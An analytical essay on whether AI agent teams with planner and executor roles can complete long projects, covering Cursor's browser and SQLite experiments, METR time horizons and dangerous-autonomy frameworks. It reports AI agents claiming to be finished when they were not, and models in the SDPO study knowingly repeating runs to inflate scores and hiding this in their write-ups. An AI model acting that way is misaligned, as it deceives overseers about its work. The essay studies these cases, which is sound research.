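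If this pattern is strong enough, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. A manager agent would spend its working week dividing up the current goal, and other agents would each do one part. They would rely on written records because no agent would remember the whole project.

Cotra doubts that splitting a long project among agents will fully work. People on such projects benefit from context that nobody writes down, and she suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this context might itself take a person two months, or about 330 hours. An agent with an 80-hour horizon could then do every part and still be unable to write the plan. But she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far better records than human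 teams.

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an engineer who helped create Google Docs is more pessimistic. Three people built the first version in about four months and could keep the whole system in their heads. The engineer's next company spent about 100 person-years on a system for analyzing logs. That work required planning changes over several years and finding single fixes for whole categories of problems. The skills that were enough for Google Docs would have been "utterly inadequate" for it. If this is typical, $q$ in the simple model falls as projects grow, and an agent that can plan a one-year project may fail at a larger one.

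The engineer also points out that people learn about the project by doing subtasks, and that twenty small lessons from different subtasks can together justify changing the plan. Those lessons are lost if each executor forgets everything when it finishes.

### Measuring a project by team time

Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. For a project whose parts don't depend on each other, with one person per part, team time is roughly

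$$T_{\text{team}}=T_{\text{plan}}+\max_i T_i+T_{\text{join}}$$

where $T_i$ is the time for part $i$. Suppose that a database takes one person 2,000 hours, with 80 for planning, 46 for each of 40 parts and 80 for joining them. A team could finish it in 206 hours. If the planning took 330 hours instead of 80, the time for one person would rise by only about an eighth, but the team time would more than double, to 456 hours. Team time therefore depends much more on planning than the usual time horizon does.

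According to Cotra, the time a task takes one person and the time it takes a team have been very similar for METR's tasks so far, because those tasks are short and hard to divide. The two measures could soon diverge. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, time horizons measured by one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially.

Existing tests can't settle this question. Most work that takes people months involves collaboration, but METR (2026) notes that its self-contained tasks don't include it. So it is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

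### Cursor's web browser

Cursor had already tried something close to Cotra's idea. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, began by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a web browser and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the project and often said it had succeeded when it was far from finished.

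Lin next gave several agents equal rank and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the locks too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Lin replaced the locks with a simpler mechanism, but without a hierarchy the agents still avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, January 2026).

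Separating planning from execution helped, but it took several attempts to get right. When one agent wrote the whole plan in advance, the system had to wait for the slowest executor and couldn't adjust to new problems. When a single agent both planned and managed the work, it sometimes stopped launching other agents, did the work itself, or claimed to be finished when it wasn't. Lin concluded that this agent had too many roles.

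In the final design, a main planner wrote no code and could hand whole areas of the browser to subplanners, which could divide them further. Each executor did one task without information about the rest of the system, then sent its planner a note with what it had done, what it had found and any concerns. The planner can therefore keep what an executor learned, which partly answers the objection about lost lessons.

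The system ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) installed the browser and found that real pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches. At its release, the project was failing its own automated checks and had no build instructions. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

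Lin also found that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. This is consistent with planning and execution being separate skills, but it is weak evidence because Lin gives no scores and GPT-5.2 is the newer model. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026), Lin said that the general models, including GPT-5.1, coped better with instructions about working in a team and without a user. GPT-5.2 may therefore have done better because it followed unusual instructions more reliably, not because it was better at dividing the work of building a browser into tasks.

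People did some of the planning. They supplied the official web standards and reference screenshots and split the work on the browser into several streams, each with its own group of agents on its own machine. Within a stream, the planner agents chose the tasks, and nobody steered them during a run. Between runs, Lin rewrote the instructions when the results were poor. For example, early agents spent their time on obscure features because their instructions were to implement the standards, with no indication of what mattered most.

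The first version also ended up with an architecture that could never have grown into a full browser. Lin calls this a failure of the initial specification, but choosing an architecture that can grow is part of a planner's job. A good human planner would probably have asked what the browser would eventually have to do.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

In July 2026, Cursor tried almost exactly the database project used as an example throughout this discussion. As Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Cursor gave agents the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database, and told them to build all of SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents had no access to the internet, the original program, its source code or its tests. Cursor graded the results with a suite of millions of queries with known correct answers, which the agents didn't know existed.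 People then checked the code and the record of each run for cheating.

The experiment compared Cursor's earlier scaffold with a new one, using the same models and time. After four hours, the databases built with the old scaffold answered between 11% and 77% of the queries correctly, and those built with the new one answered between 73% and 85%. Every run with the new scaffold later reached 100%. With the old scaffold, one mix of models also reached 100% and another reached 97%. Cursor paused a third mix before its second hour because the agents were mostly interfering with each other's work.

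Lin tested four combinations of planner and executor and ran two more that Cursor graded only informally. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each.

| Planner | Executor | Cost | Final grade with new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
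| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | Informal |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | Informal |

This is better evidence of planning by models than the browser is. The planners had to turn a long manual into a set of components without tests to show what to do next. In the new Grok run, they chose nine components early and never added another. In the old run, they had 54 by the end, including three separate packages for SQL, the query language, because planners were unknowingly duplicating each other's work.

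The same model planned in both Grok runs, so the improvement came from the scaffold, which people designed. Its rules were mostly about delegation and integration:

- Planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project decided the same question.
- Agents recorded decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to refer to the document. In the earlier example, the executors writing the sorting code and the indexes would then both find the same rule on empty values.
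- When two agents changed the same code, a third agent with no stake in either change combined them.
- Several reviewers checked the work, some seeing everything an executor had done and others only the finished code.

The old Grok run produced more than 70,000 conflicts between changes before Cursor paused it, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In January, Lin had written that executors could handle such conflicts themselves. By July he thought they handled them badly, perhaps partly because the system's rate had risen from a peak of about 1,000 changes an hour to about 1,000 a second. The new scaffold differed from the old one in many ways, so the results don't show which differences mattered most.

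### What the SQLite runs leave open

The experiment can't show how good a planner has to be, because Cursor tested only strong models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5). If a much weaker planner had also reached 100%, most of the success would be attributable to the scaffold.

It is also unclear whether Cursor tried a weak executor. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large project need the most capable models, and that cheaper ones can follow a sufficiently detailed plan. Composer 2.5 is cheap, but The Decoder reports that it performs about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5, so its success doesn't show that a good plan can make up for poor execution.

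Five models in two roles make 25 possible pairings, and Cursor graded four of them. Lin would like to run all 25, but we would still learn little from the final grades on this project, because every pairing Cursor graded reached the maximum. Crossed experiments on short tasks did at least produce different scores.

Cost is more informative than the grade here. With Composer as executor, replacing Opus with Fable as planner raised the total from $1,339 to $2,234. Fable itself cost slightly less than Opus, but its executors used several times as many tokens and cost more than $1,300, compared with $411 under Opus. The database was about twice as long, at 9,908 lines of code against 4,645. Fable's plan may have left more for the executors to work out, or it may have specified a more elaborate design. One run of each mix isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from chance. An assessor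 could still use the cost of reaching a fixed grade to compare planners that all eventually succeed.

Price per token explains only part of the cost gap between the cheapest and most expensive graded runs. The executors cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 filled both roles and $411 when Opus planned and Composer executed. The Decoder attributes the gap almost entirely to Composer's lower price, but the GPT-5.5 run also used 14.7 billion tokens in total, compared with 2.6 billion for the Opus and Composer run.

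Even a perfect grade is limited evidence of planning skill. The hidden suite checks the answers to queries, so it hardly tests how well the planners handled crash recovery. A database could presumably score 100% and still lose data in a power cut. SQLite is also famous and its source code is public, so withholding the code from the agents' files did not keep it out of the models' training. A planner that remembers how SQLite is organized needs less skill to divide the work.

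Cursor is also reporting on its own product. It sells software for running teams of agents and makes Composer, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. SpaceX, whose AI division develops Grok, recently bought Cursor's maker. The three cheapest runs all used Composer or Grok as executor. Lin had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it because it went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the instructions for it. The remaining mixes therefore all worked with Cursor's existing instructions. Cursor has published the code from one run, which used Opus in both roles, but that run is one of the two it graded only informally.

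### A C compiler without a planner

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project of February 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The project had no planner. Each agent chose what to do next, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by writing a small text file. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

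Agents of equal rank had failed at Cursor but succeeded here. The model was newer and there were far fewer agents than in Cursor's largest runs, but the tests probably made the biggest difference. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback. A suite with hundreds of independent failing tests is already a list of subtasks, and each agent could take a different one.

The method stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Building it is one huge task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler the agents could treat as correct. The test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the problem. If it failed, an agent could narrow down the selection until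 it found the faulty file. Each agent could then work on different files and fix different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those required another technique.

The agents could fix the bugs once they had separate ones to work on, but they had no way to divide the work until a person supplied one. This is the clearest example in these projects of agents being better at execution than at decomposition. It doesn't prove that Claude couldn't have thought of the GCC comparison, because Carlini hadn't given any agent the job of organizing the others.

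Carlini also supplied the overall goal, parts of the design and the rule for claiming tasks. He gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. The agents chose the order of most of the work and all the details of the code. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, even after Carlini added stricter automatic checks, which suggests that integration was getting harder as the compiler grew. The agents never produced a small enough version of one part needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, so the compiler uses GCC for that step.

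Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, drew a similar distinction after reviewing the code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) summarizes Lattner's view that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

Rewriting an existing program requires even less decomposition, because the original is already divided into parts. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of a prerelease version of Fable 5 did most of the work of moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. The project's size is therefore better evidence of their ability to execute than of their ability to plan.

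### Who divided the work on Navier–Stokes?

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. The agents took 88 hours from launch to solution, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, at a cost that OpenAI executives put in the "millions of dollars", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports.

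People made the largest planning decisions that OpenAI has described. They chose the problems and assigned different versions of each to separate groups of agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. This division didn't require much insight, since it covered both possible answers. The later decision to focus on Navier–Stokes mattered more. Nearly 100 agents had unexpectedly solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, after about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.

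The researchers also encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later, they used OpenAI's Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. A model did part of the integration, but people decided when to do it and what to do with the results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

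OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the work. The agents could communicate, and they may have had planners that split the proof into smaller results for others to prove. Or they may have worked mostly on competing ideas until one succeeded, which would resemble repeated attempts more than a planned project. The published totals are consistent with both arrangements, but only the first would be evidence of decomposition at that scale.

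### Could one agent have done it?

None of these projects included a fair comparison with a single agent. Cursor's SQLite runs with the same model as planner and worker still used a team of many agents. Lin's early attempt at a browser used one agent, but with an older model and a much simpler scaffold than the final system.

Annoyed by the publicity around Cursor's browser project, an outside developer soon built a basic browser by directing a single Codex agent for three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's. Willison tried it too and was impressed by how well it displayed pages. The agent wasn't autonomous, because a person did much of the planning, but one executor with a skilled human planner was enough to build a basic browser. Much of the work done by Cursor's thousands of agents was evidently unnecessary for that goal.

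Single models can also complete some long projects without a human planner. The research group Epoch AI tests them on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. As with SQLite, the model may have seen the original program during training. The Decoder reports that another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human involvement and cost $2,600. A long project therefore doesn't necessarily require a team just to keep going.

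The toolkit was longer than either of the databases Composer built under the new scaffold. Lines of code are a poor measure of difficulty, especially across programming languages, but SQLite may not have been beyond a single agent by July 2026. Teams of agents have now finished work that would take people months, and they can do it faster than one agent that handles every part in turn. To find out whether they can also finish projects that a single agent can't, Cursor could give one agent the same manual, the same model and as many tokens as the team used, with no four-hour limit.

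## Do planning skill and single-agent time horizon rise together?

Cursor's planners were all leading models that also do well alone, so their success with the database could reflect general ability as much as special skill at planning. If planning skill rises with the single-agent time horizon, assessors can estimate it from the horizon and skip a separate test. If it doesn't, two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in what they can achieve with a team of agents.

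### Two hypotheses

Under the shared-ability hypothesis, one general ability $\theta$ determines both a model's planner score, $P=f(\theta)$, and its time horizon, $H=g(\theta)$, and both functions increase with $\theta$. Apart from measurement error, a model with a longer horizon would then also be a better planner, and any training that raises one measure would raise the other.

Under the separate-skills hypothesis, planning also depends on a second ability $\varphi$, so $P=f(\theta,\varphi)$, while the horizon depends on $\varphi$ much less or not at all. Some models should then have equal horizons but clearly different planner scores, as A and B do, and some training methods should change one measure while leaving the other almost unchanged. The differences in planner scores would have to persist across projects and executors, because a planner can score well just by suiting one particular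 team.

Planning skill and single-agent time horizon may well rise together only partly. Planner scores and log horizons could have a correlation of 0.8 across models, which would seem to strongly support a shared ability, and still rank about one pair of models in five in opposite orders, assuming both measures are normally distributed.

A correlation of 0.8 could also arise without any shared ability, because newer models tend to be better at everything. If release date explained 80% of the variation in each measure, the two would correlate at 0.8 even if nothing else connected them. The useful comparison is therefore between models released around the same time.

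Models could rank in exactly the same order on planning skill and time horizon and still plan poorly. METR has found that time horizons in other fields grow exponentially, much as they do in software, but at very different levels. Planning skill could follow the same pattern and lag years behind. An assessor could then predict it from the time horizon, but only after measuring the gap.

### Evidence for a shared ability

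One number per model goes a long way in summarizing benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics benchmarks in this way, using item-response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting this formula assumes a single ability and doesn't prove that there is one. Epoch AI has also looked for common factors in benchmark scores without assuming how many there are. It found one main factor, plus a second linked to agentic skill.

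Different abilities have also started improving faster at about the same time. Epoch AI compared several possible trends for four measures of progress and found that three had accelerated: its general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The trend that fit best was one straight line for models that reason before answering and another for those that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Much the same changes in training seem to have improved performance on both mathematics and long software tasks, as one would expect if they share an underlying ability.

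The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

Fithian used item-response theory to estimate time horizons for 26 AIs on 228 METR tasks. Allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with the time humans need improved predictions of held-out results. But each task's score combines planning and execution, so even a perfect fit couldn't show that they are the same ability.

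Epoch AI's factor analysis has a similar limitation. It can reveal a planning factor only if good planners and good executors score differently on some of the benchmarks, which rarely happens on end-to-end tests. The second factor may separate models that act well from models that answer questions well, but a time horizon already measures how well a model acts. The main factor also leaves out a lot. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index tried some of Epoch AI's real work, and both fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

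### The planning inside a long task

We can expect the two to rise together for a more direct reason, which is that no agent can finish a long task without planning it. On a task that takes a person several days, an agent has to decide what to build first, keep track of what works and abandon approaches that don't. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, and an agent that planned very badly would presumably not get that far. Opus 4.6 also benefited only slightly from a separate planner, which fits this view.

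How much the horizon reveals about planning depends on why models fail at long tasks. A researcher with experience at METR has suggested five possible reasons:

- Long tasks are less well defined and so require more judgment, or taste.
- They require specialized know-how that is hard to look up.
- They take more steps, each with some chance of a random failure.
- They take models beyond the shorter tasks they trained on, and a model's own mistakes can lead to more mistakes.
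- They require managing time and other resources, and changing strategy when an approach fails.

Judgment and resource management are mostly planning, while the other three reasons mostly concern execution. If bad planning usually stops models, horizons can't grow much until planning improves. But if the usual causes are random failures and accumulated errors, more reliable execution alone could lengthen horizons a great deal. The researcher is confident that random failures are part of the explanation, doubts that missing expertise explains much on METR's tasks, and thinks people often neglect resource management.

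Working alone also leaves out part of the planner's job. An agent that builds the whole database itself can apply the rule on empty values wherever it matters without telling anyone else about it. An agent could therefore have a one-month time horizon without ever having practiced delegation.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update offers some evidence that planning skill and time horizon diverge. Alongside tasks that a program can score, it included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

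On METR's coding and optimization tasks, by contrast, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The shared-ability hypothesis allows for this gap between the two kinds of task. The results would count against it only if models with longer horizons were no better at judgment than models with shorter ones. The evaluation-design task can't show this, because models can't be ranked if none of their designs is useful. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, as the hypothesis would predict.

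Designing an evaluation resembles planning in some ways, because the designer has to decide what to measure, which tasks would measure it and how to combine the scores. Scoring a philosophical argument involves judgment but doesn't require dividing up work.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently discovered. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, were each asked to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide what to try next.

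On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for that and for out-of-scope gains reduced the figure to 15%. Fable's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and their records show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable's write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out.

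Follow-up tests complicate the first impression that the agents were competent at running experiments but bad at deciding which ones to run. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorized details of the SDPO paper during training but still failed to match its results. Astra got the best score by building on a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the original score even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

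Giving Fable the paper is close to giving it a plan, so the paper should have solved the problem if Fable had lacked only a good idea. Owen and Bye therefore conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. But a paper still leaves many decisions to the reader, including when to keep going after a bad result, so some of what they call execution may be smaller-scale planning. Either way, the experiment doesn't show models that execute far better than they plan.

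*InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and scientific tasks, scores the novelty of an agent's approach separately from its improvement over the best known solution. Some agents came up with novel approaches but couldn't make them work reliably enough to improve much on that solution.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe in more detail what goes wrong. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent got six days on each question, with $3,000 for model calls, further computing credit and full web access. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would grade a conference submission.

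The agent completed all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The highest mark for any aspect of either paper was 3 out of 4, for originality. The agent's proposed directions closely resembled those of the human researchers, so it apparently began with sensible ideas. It then tested them on small datasets it had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

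Most of what went wrong after that involved planning:

- In both runs, the agent dropped its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterward.
- It spent less than half of its budget for model calls and stopped with hours to spare, although neither paper met its own standard.
- Over dozens of revisions, its AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, and the agent responded by adding caveats.

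The agent also ignored explicit instructions, including page limits, which is a failure in any role. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex scaffold, they saw nearly all the same problems, so neither the model alone nor the scaffold alone explains them.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but given the low grades and the agent's own negative reviews, bias probably didn't decide the outcome. Even so, the rejections may not help much in choosing between the two hypotheses, because an agent with no special weakness in planning could easily have failed too. The human researchers had spent months on these questions. Suppose one of the projects would take a person 500 hours. On METR's S-shaped curve, with the slope from its 2025 data, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have about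 a 7.5% chance of success, so it would fail both of two such attempts 86% of the time.

The runs show that finishing the engineering wasn't enough, and that choosing and revising the approach was a large part of the problem. In the simple model, $p$ was high for the engineering subtasks and $q\times r$ was low. But planning a project of several months may itself be a very long task, in which case an AI model with a longer horizon would presumably also plan better. Repeating the test with several AI models of known horizon would show whether planning improves with horizon.

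### Research judgment is only a proxy

The research studies are relevant here because dividing up a project and choosing good research both require decisions whose results take a long time to appear. Someone who can't recognize a failing experiment may also fail to notice that the work of building a database has been divided badly. But the person dividing that work knows what the finished product should do, because the manual describes it. A researcher often has to decide what would count as an answer, whether anyone would care about it and how much evidence is enough. A good project manager might have no talent for these decisions, and a brilliant researcher might be unable to write instructions that others can follow.

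Opus 4.8 wrote the two rejected papers, but it also planned one of Cursor's SQLite runs, which produced a database that answered every test query correctly. The comparison is far from exact, because Cursor's scaffold and the model's probable memory of SQLite made the planning easier. Still, an assessor who had seen only the papers might have badly underestimated how well the model could lead a software project.

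The same caution applies to how AI companies divide work between people and agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This looks like strong executors working for human planners. But OpenAI also wants to preserve human control, so the arrangement doesn't show that its agents would be bad at setting priorities.

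### How training could separate them

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good results, so it works best where a program can check the results quickly. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This favors execution over planning, because planning mistakes usually take longer to show.

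The same amount of practice provides far more feedback on short tasks than on long ones. Ten thousand hours of work can yield 10,000 results on one-hour tasks, but only 20 on 500-hour projects. Each of those 20 results depends on hundreds of decisions and gives little indication of which were good. If developers train mostly on short, checkable tasks, execution should improve faster than planning. That fits with what Epoch AI observed: the measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

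Checkable rewards can train planning too. A suite of database queries can score a whole project, including how the planner divided it. The obstacle is the time and money needed to produce each result, which should fall as models get faster and cheaper.

Training can also raise a model's measured horizon without much change in its general ability. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could do this by training a model on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems like those in METR's tests. Only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, so one or two more successes would have lengthened the horizon noticeably. METR has since added tasks, but any small suite has the same basic problem. A model whose measured horizon rose by an hour this way might be no better at planning a database.

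Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how training can target planning instead. The planner learns to create subagents and give them subtasks. The subagents stay fixed, as in the smaller system that Liu and colleagues trained, so any lasting improvement in the team has to come from the planner.

Planning may not be the only skill this training improves, because the training changes the same model that would do the work without subagents. Learning to divide a problem among subagents might help the model organize its own work, and so lengthen its time horizon. It might also teach habits useful only with subagents, such as starting many at once.

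In SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues gave every planner the same pool of six smaller models. Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other planner, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time by working in parallel. Kimi came second to GPT-5.4 on two of the delegation tasks, the treasure hunt and finding the causes of software failures, but its average over all eight tasks was 32.81, ninth out of ten. So a planner that learned with fixed subagents does not automatically do well with other executors, tasks and software. Without scores for the same model before that training, though, nobody can say how much it gained.

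### SwarmBench beside METR's horizons

Comparing planner scores with time horizons would test the two hypotheses, but hardly any models have both. The table compares five of SwarmBench's planners with METR's list as of its May 2026 update.

| Planner | SwarmBench average | On METR's list? | Closest relative on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.49 | Yes | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.51 | No | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
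| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.38 | No | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.63 | No | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.81 | No | Kimi K2 Thinking |

METR's list doesn't name the other five planners. It includes some unspecified Qwen models from June 2025, which might include Qwen3-30b but not the more recent Qwen3.5. So only one model, or at most two, has both measures. One model can't be ranked, and with two, the measures would give the same ranking half the time by chance.

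Using the most closely related models instead would defeat the purpose, because Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking might differ most in the ability the comparison is supposed to detect.

Measuring horizons for all ten planners would still leave the correlation uncertain. A measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. The horizons are also uncertain. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), enlarging the task suite reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models outgrow the suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Errors of this size could easily change the order of models with similar horizons.

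Planner scores are also hard to interpret, because planning may not be a single skill. If it were, the ten planners should rank in roughly the same order on every SwarmBench task. The rank correlation, calculated from the scores Gao and colleagues published, is 0.79 between collecting files from a website and filling in tables from web searches, but only 0.05 between collecting files and the treasure hunt. Without GPT-5.4, the second correlation drops to about −0.3. Treasure-hunt scores are very low, so some of the disagreement is noise. But if planners' rankings really do differ this much between kinds of planning, whether planning skill rises with time horizon will depend on which kind the tester measures.

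### The dataset that would decide it

A convincing dataset would include about 30 models, with several from each of a few short periods, so that release date couldn't explain the results. For each one, testers would measure three things:

- a time horizon on tasks that even the strongest models don't always finish
- an executor score, from projects where the tester supplies the plan
- a planner score, from about 40 projects of various sizes that use the same reliable executors for every model and limit the size of each subtask

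The projects should differ in kind as well as size, with some well-known products like SQLite and some that could not have been in any model's training data. Each planner should also attempt some of the projects without executors, to show how much of the work it can do itself.

The analysis would begin by predicting planner scores from everything else:

$$P_i=a+b\ln(H_i)+c\,E_i+d\,t_i+u_i$$

Here $E_i$ is model $i$'s executor score, $t_i$ is its release date and $u_i$ is the part of its planner score that the other measures don't explain. The shared-ability hypothesis implies that $u_i$ is mostly noise. Researchers could test this by splitting the projects into two random halves and calculating $u_i$ separately for each. If models that did better than predicted on one half also did so on the other, planning would involve something that the horizon and executor score don't measure.

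A badly measured horizon could produce the same pattern. If METR's tasks underestimated a model's horizon, its planner score would look surprisingly high for that horizon on both halves. Each half therefore needs a horizon measured on a different set of tasks, and repeating the planner test with a second group of executors would also be wise.

Testing 30 models on 40 projects would take 1,200 runs. At $1,339 each, the price of the cheapest SQLite run that Cursor graded, they would cost about $1.6 million, though many of the projects could be smaller and cost less. Measuring time horizons also requires timing people on long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The planner test wouldn't need human times for whole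 projects, because every model would attempt the same projects.

A training experiment could give a clearer answer for less money. Researchers would train two copies of one open model with the same amount of computing, one to direct fixed subagents and the other to work alone on checkable tasks. Both would then take the horizon and planner tests. If each copy improved only on the measure it had trained for, the skills would be separable, at least in that model. If both copies improved about equally on both measures, a shared ability would be the better explanation. The planner test would need executors and projects that were absent from both copies' training, since a planner might otherwise score higher just because it had learned the quirks of its own subagents.

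## Should dangerous-autonomy assessments score the two separately?

Without such a dataset, assessors have to decide whether to test planning separately before they know how much a separate test would add to the time-horizon measurement. Current rules give them little guidance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists planning separately from autonomy, but the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not, and none of the four documents sets a threshold for planning.

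### What the frameworks ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) commits the company to holding back very capable models until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Others, including autonomous replication and long-range autonomy, remain research categories because OpenAI doesn't yet understand them well enough or can't yet evaluate them. Planning and delegation appear in neither group. OpenAI only tracks capabilities it can measure, so planning is unlikely to qualify until someone has a good test for it. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

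A fivefold speedup in AI progress that lasts several months can trigger the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is far too late, because about three years' worth of progress would come first. It proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, or roughly 330 working hours, which is between three and four doublings from 27 hours. This would give earlier warning than OpenAI's rule, but it leaves out what a team with a good planner might do.

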